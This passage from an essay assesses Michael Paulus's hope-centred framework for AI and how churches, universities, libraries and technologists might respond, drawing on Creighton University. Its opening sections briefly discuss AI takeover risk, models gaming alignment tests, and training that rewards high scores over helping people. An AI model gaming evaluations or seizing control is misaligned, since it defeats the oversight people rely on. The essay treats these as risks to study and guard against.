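Paulus does not apply his questions to this risk in the lecture, but the one about structural agency comes closest to covering it. A company that took that question seriously would list the decisions it now leaves to its models and check that its staff could still reverse them. Paulus assumes that people can do this checking, but Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who hosted Christiano's lectures, doubts that they will be able to. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes him comparing human control of a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an adult.

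The question about reformation is also useful, because a company would have to explain how it could shut a model down. But Paulus's wording fits failures that people survive and learn from. When a hiring program turns out to be biased, people can notice, complain and replace it. After a takeover of the kind Christiano describes, nobody would have the power to make repairs, so people would need to reject the system before it failed.

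The whole industry does badly on knowledge augmentation, because people are building AI systems faster than they are learning what the systems would do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the tests.

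The other two headings help less. Under reflective attention, Paulus asks which goals people have identified, but the danger is that a model will pursue different ones. Field explains that researchers worry that training rewards a model for a high score rather than for helping people. A laboratory could consult widely about its goals and still train a model that does not pursue them. Under ethical foundation, a system could do well by treating everyone fairly and still take over later.

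Paulus also doesn't give users a way to distinguish a small risk from a large one. The answers to his questions could be the same whether the chance of catastrophe was one in a thousand or one in two. He also offers no rule for when to stop. Christiano argues that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Constantin reports that he thinks this would take months, possibly up to a year. If a rival could steal the methods and race ahead, a company that later slowed down for safety would gain little. Christiano concedes that few people share his view, but he does specify what should stop and when it could start again.

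Thresholds can serve a similar purpose. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Because Anthropic had committed to a threshold, outsiders could dispute whether its models had crossed it.

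Paulus says that his five questions follow an "integral futures" approach, which combines forecasting with cultural criticism and public participation. But the forecasting is missing, because none of the questions is about how likely a disaster is or how bad it would be. He could add such questions without changing his method.

### Discernment, safety work and hope

Paulus could best reply that the scorecard is a tool for discernment and presupposes technical safety work. A hospital ethics committee asks who should get a scan and relies on engineers to test whether the scanner leaks radiation. Similarly, a church or university could use Paulus's questions to decide what it wants from AI and leave measuring risk to groups like METR.

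Those people also have to use judgment, because they have no settled way to turn their evidence into a probability. METR could suspect that the models had crossed a warning threshold and still call the risk low. Thresholds can also change, as when Anthropic revised the one for automated AI research after its previous risk report.

Even if we knew the exact probability, we would still have to decide who may accept the risk for everyone else. According to Constantin, Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. If so, the staff of two companies have a great deal of say over a risk to other people's lives. Paulus asks whether goals are "sufficiently critical, diverse, and participatory," which gives the rest of the world good grounds to object, even if the risk is only 1 percent.

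This reply is partly persuasive, but the lecture does not mention any such division of labor. Someone who used the scorecard alone could approve a system whose own makers gave it a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe. Paulus could prevent that by requiring, before any of the five questions are asked, that nobody deploy a system unless independent experts have good evidence that people can keep control of it, however well it does on the questions.

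Hope cannot replace that evidence. Paulus's hope is compatible with a bad forecast but does not improve it. Hope may help people keep working when the odds are poor, but so can fear. Christiano calls a takeover "something we should be working incredibly hard to avoid," and he tells developers what to do about it, so Paulus's complaint about the killer-machine film does not apply to Christiano.

Christiano's hope is closer to what Paulus calls optimism. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarizes his view that no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence, and that he hopes AI systems will find the solution themselves as they rapidly improve. This is a prediction about machines, and if it is wrong, people may not get a second attempt. Christians who trust God's promise have as much reason as anyone to want a better plan.

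## What he asks of churches, universities, libraries and technologists

Paulus's own plan begins with three ways people respond to a technology, which he describes in his interview with AI and Faith using social media as his example. One person rejects a platform because it harms them and others. Another dislikes the platform but stays to keep up with friends. A third sees AI's downsides but also sees ways it could help people flourish, and works toward those. Paulus favors this last response, which he calls "proactive design."

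He had given his reasons three years earlier in a post about universities. In Patheos' *Digital Transformation*, he writes that rejection is "not entirely open to most of us," which is true of anyone whose employer relies on the software. Most people default to critical acceptance, moderating their use but otherwise taking the technology as it is. Paulus thinks people can shape the technology itself, and that changes as large as the present ones require them to. In his theses on technology, he calls technologies "neither inevitable nor neutral," so people could have designed them differently.

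Rejection and acceptance are choices a user makes about a particular platform, while Paulus places proactive design at "a more macro level," so the three are not quite alternatives. A teenager can delete an app but cannot redesign it, while an engineer could quit the same app and then build a better one. Paulus also leaves room for rejection, since his scorecard includes the question of how people may reject a system that fails. Proactive design is mostly a job for groups with some power over technology, and the groups he addresses have very different amounts of that power.

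### Churches

Paulus gives churches his least detailed advice. In the lecture, he says that Christians stay aligned with the biblical story through "formative practices," meaning worshiping and learning together, and praying and serving individually. He says these cultivate hope, faith and love. He covers this in one sentence, with a footnote citing an essay about higher education. He does not say there what a congregation should do differently because of AI, or whether a pastor may use a chatbot to write a sermon.

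Paulus found shared reflection missing from *AI 2041*, where the characters who stopped to reflect did so alone. A church congregation already brings together people of different ages and jobs every week, and they could discuss how their phones and workplaces affect them. They wouldn't need to buy anything or learn to program.

Paulus also wants religious people to take part in public debate. The group AI and Faith grew out of David Brenner's effort to bring together people from different traditions who were interested in AI ethics. Paulus says it started because few people were joining these discussions explicitly from a religious point of view. In the lecture, he offers it as an example of the new institutions that the philosopher Shannon Vallor had called for to close the gap between people's technological power and their moral wisdom. Paulus is a member himself. He joined in April 2018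 and serves as an advisor, according to AI and Faith's *Michael J. Paulus*.

The G20 interfaith report that Paulus cites gives religious communities the more specific task of helping to identify vulnerable groups who need protection. A local church could do this well, since its members may know who lost a benefit because of an automated decision long before any researcher does.

### Universities

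Paulus has much more to say to universities, especially Christian ones. In *Digital Wisdom for a Digital Age*, Paulus and Ingersoll (2014) reported a survey of students at Seattle Pacific University who wanted help thinking about technology's role in their spiritual lives, and introduced "digital wisdom" as a response. Paulus later used the term to mean both using digital technology wisely and using it to become wiser.

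The main statement of the idea is a 2019 essay by Paulus, Baker and Langford, *A Framework for Digital Wisdom in Higher Education*. It begins with history from Chad Wellmon's study of the German research university. In the Enlightenment, critics complained of a "plague of books" that produced useless writing and mindless distraction. Nineteenth-century reformers responded by building an institution to train people to deal with print in disciplined ways. Paulus and his co-authors call such training a "formative technology," as opposed to a material one like the printing press. They criticize today's universities for hurrying to update their software and neglecting the training.

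The essay adapts its three-part framework from the philosopher James K. A. Smith. Smith thinks people act more on what they love than on what they think, so education has to shape their desires as well as inform them.

The theological part is a shared goal, the new creation. It gives Christians a story to set against other stories about technology, such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari's account of humans upgrading themselves into gods.

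In the cultural part, students are asked to interpret their everyday technology much as they would a text. *A Framework for Digital Wisdom* (Patheos, 2018), an earlier outline, borrows Smith's questions for this, including "What kind of people does it want us to become?", and applies them to Facebook mottos such as "code wins arguments." The 2019 essay adds a 2014 study in which Facebook changed users' moods by showing them more positive or more negative posts. People who think they are only keeping up with friends may be giving up some control over how they feel.

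The last part consists of three pairs of religious practices. Meditation and fasting train attention. Sabbath and worship remind people that they receive their identity from God and do not have to achieve it. Solitude and silence help people hear how God wants them to act. Each has a classroom version. A teacher can have students do one task at a time with the network off, take notes on paper, or study without notifications. Students might also spend time in silence and then write a short reflection on it.

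Such a fast is temporary, and the student returns to the device with clearer priorities. Paulus and his colleagues disagree with the Christian writer Andy Crouch, who thinks digital technologies do almost nothing to form human beings. They side with Cathy Davidson, a scholar of education who wants more devices in classrooms so students can practice using them critically.

Much of this is good teaching advice, and an atheist could follow most of it. The theology matters more for practices that are hard to justify by results. A secular teacher might allow a break because rested students work better, but a Sabbath is supposed to be worth keeping even if it doesn't improve their work. The essay reports no trial of any of the six practices, so a university that adopted them would be relying on a long religious tradition and its teachers' judgment.

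### Libraries

Paulus (2026) arranges most of the short essays in *Hope in the Library* into three sets of ten. They present the library as an archive, a site of anticipation and a place of action, and in these roles as a source, a sign and a structure of hope. He told Hays that libraries keep the memory people need to understand their situation, prompt them to imagine other futures, and train their attention and help them act. One of the essays on the future is titled "Library 2041," presumably in answer to the story collection that had no libraries in it.

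Paulus wrote the book to counter what he calls "replacement narratives." When he became a librarian at the start of the century, he kept hearing that the internet would replace libraries and digital resources would replace print. He thought too many people in the profession, including its leaders, stressed change and forgot continuity. He argues that libraries had come through earlier changes by developing new human practices to go with new technical processes. The book's abstract calls libraries "human-scaled institutions," and in *Hope in the Library* Paulus treats them as a counterbalance to impersonal, automated systems.

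That libraries have survived past changes is only modest evidence that they will survive AI. The 2019 essay gives a better reason to want them to survive, arguing that they provide better access to information than the internet does because librarians help readers turn it into knowledge. This argument was strong against search engines but is weaker against chatbots, which also select material, explain it and answer follow-up questions. Librarians' advantage today is more that they are answerable to readers and have no reason to keep them talking.

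Paulus's practical advice concerns work. He told Hays that librarians can offer career resources and help people with "vocational discernment," or working out what work they are called to do. They can also teach AI literacy suited to different disciplines and introduce the ethical questions AI raises in every profession. Librarians also have to prepare themselves for the same changes, which he calls a "double challenge."

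His next book, tentatively titled *A PARADIGM for the Future of Work*, is meant to offer a framework for creating meaningful work with AI. The earlier *Automation and Apocalypse* (Paulus, 2022) compares three visions of the future of work. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, automation makes people nearly obsolete. The philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of work and looks for meaning elsewhere. In Revelation, as Paulus reads it, both work and automation may take part in the transformation of the world.

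Discernment helps a graduate choose among several job openings, but someone whose occupation has disappeared also needs an income, which libraries cannot provide.

### Technologists

Paulus wants technologists to know what a system is for before they build it. In his 2024 essay, he says people should first clarify their hopes and fears, then confront the ethical problems with "clarity about desirable futures." The problems he lists are biased data, surveillance, exploitation, algorithms that are hard to explain, the "abduction of attention" and the outsourcing of human agency. In his theses, he holds designers and users jointly responsible.

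The order is important because a company that sets out to maximize viewing time and hires an ethicist afterward has already decided what its product is for. If a team building a news app decided at the start that the app should leave people better informed, it could test whether readers had learned anything and accept shorter visits.

Beyond that, Paulus leaves the details to others, including how well a company must be able to explain an algorithm, and to whom. His concerns about discrimination and surveillance can also conflict. To find out whether a hiring program discriminates by race, a company needs data on applicants' race, and collecting it means more surveillance. An engineer who takes both concerns seriously will want to know how to weigh them against each other.

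He comes closest to setting a limit in his last thesis, where he writes that "human creation should be constrained." He candidly counts it as only half a thesis because the right limits are ambiguous, but technologists probably need more help with this than with anything else on his list. They already know that bias is bad but disagree about when to stop.

### What has happened at Creighton

*Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 document on AI, calls on Catholic universities to be "great laboratories of hope." *Wisdom Old and New*, a Creighton research project, cites the phrase as a reason for the university to consider how it will respond to AI. Paulus developed his account of hope at a Protestant university and now works at a Catholic one, where the church is asking for much the same kind of hope.

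At Creighton University, Paulus leads the library's emerging technologies initiative, which covers AI, virtual reality and a makerspace. He has given a campus lecture called "The Place of AI in a Hope-Filled Future." He is also due to direct the Institute for Adaptive Intelligence, which Creighton said it would launch in fall 2026. Its planned work includes supporting interdisciplinary courses, training staff, finding research opportunities and forming public partnerships. It is unclear whether the institute has opened.

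His colleagues do much of the teaching. The Creightonian's *Creighton libraries lead AI literacy* describes the work of Yvonne Dooley, who heads research and instruction, and librarians Ian Hughes and Rose Melonis. They visit classes to explain how AI works, how to check what it produces and whose perspectives its data may leave out. Melonis warns students that chatbots confidently invent answers, though she says research tools that draw on vetted databases do this less. Hughes calls it all "just a different type of information literacy." Dooley's biggest difficulty is persuading professors to let the librarians into their classrooms.

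According to *Creighton at the forefront of AI education for all undergraduates*, Creighton University's core curriculum, which Guy McHendry directs, requires every undergraduate to show that they can use generative AI effectively and analyze the ethics of using it. Professors decide how students meet the requirement. In a history course, students use AI to fake photographs and documents for a hoax and present them to the class, which teaches them to distrust such evidence. Exercise science students ask AI for exercise plans for imaginary patients and check the plans against published research. Nursing students discuss who is responsible when an AI system contributes to a clinical error.

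All of this fits what Paulus recommends, but little of it depends on his theological argument. A university with no interest in the Book of Revelation could run the same courses, and many librarians would teach students to check a chatbot's sources even if they didn't know the idea of the apocalyptic imagination.

### Does it help students learn?

Creighton University describes these assignments but gives no results for how much students learned from them.

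In his 2019 essay, Paulus asks universities to choose technology that augments students' engagement with knowledge rather than simply accept automation. That seems sensible, since a student who has AI explain a problem probably learns more than one who has AI solve it. But the benefit may depend on the subject and the student, so a teacher who follows his advice should test whether students understand the material without AI.

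Creighton's exercise science assignment shows why the distinction can be hard to apply. The AI writes a plan, and the student judges it. Students might learn as much from finding a bad recommendation as from writing a good one, or they might learn to criticize plans they could not write themselves. The university could find out by having half the class write their own plans before they see the AI's.

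A test of that kind would reveal little about silence, Sabbath or fasting, because these practices are meant to change what students pay attention to and want. A student could gain a good deal from them without doing better in chemistry. Universities that want evidence for these practices will need another measure, perhaps asking students a year later whether they still use their phones as they intended.

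### When a few companies build the models

A library could teach every student on campus to question a chatbot, and a church could pray, study and serve faithfully, without affecting how the company that makes the chatbot trains it. Paulus acknowledges in his theses that new technologies create "new asymmetries of power," along with divides in access, literacy and wisdom.

Paulus thinks people gain power by acting together through institutions, as they did in ancient cities. He thinks they can do more this way than Jacques Ellul called for. Ellul saw no way to steer the technological system and ended by appealing to individual responsibility and resistance. In the lecture, Paulus cites K. Wayne Yang, who studies how universities can equip students to take over colonial technologies and reassemble them for other ends. Paulus calls for more organizations like AI and Faith, and hopes they will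 help people develop AI that advances justice and peace.

The history of print offers some support. The German reformers did not need to control the presses, because they could change what people did with books. But a company can alter an AI model overnight, which no printer can do to a book that a library has bought. AI systems, unlike books, also carry out tasks on their own. As they do more of this, users' habits will probably matter less, and the decisions of the companies that train the systems will matter more.

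Institutions have some ways to influence those companies. A large group of universities could refuse to buy any product whose maker will not protect students' data. Churches can speak to legislators, and a pope can address the whole industry, as Leo did in *Magnifica Humanitas*. Such measures could work on privacy or bias, where customers and voters know what they are asking for. They are less likely to change how a leading laboratory trains its next model, because universities are only some of its customers and few outsiders know what it is doing. Laws could do more, but Paulus has not explained how a group like AI and Faith would turn moral agreement into a law.

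The funding for the initiative Paulus leads at Creighton complicates his answer. Mertes (2024), in *Google.org invests in AI learning at Creighton*, reports that Google's philanthropic arm gave it $250,000. Google had by then invested more than $6 billion in its data center campus in Council Bluffs, across the river from Omaha, so the grant was small for the company, though useful to a library. Paulus said at the time that students would learn about AI's practical applications, ethical questions and "how public policy can shape its future uses."

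Paulus wants libraries to be a counterbalance to automated systems, which is harder for a library that takes money from a company that builds them. Nothing suggests that Google has influenced what the librarians teach, but a librarian at Creighton may eventually conclude that students should avoid a Google product. Paulus could prepare for that by publishing the terms of the grant and making sure the library can afford to lose the next one.
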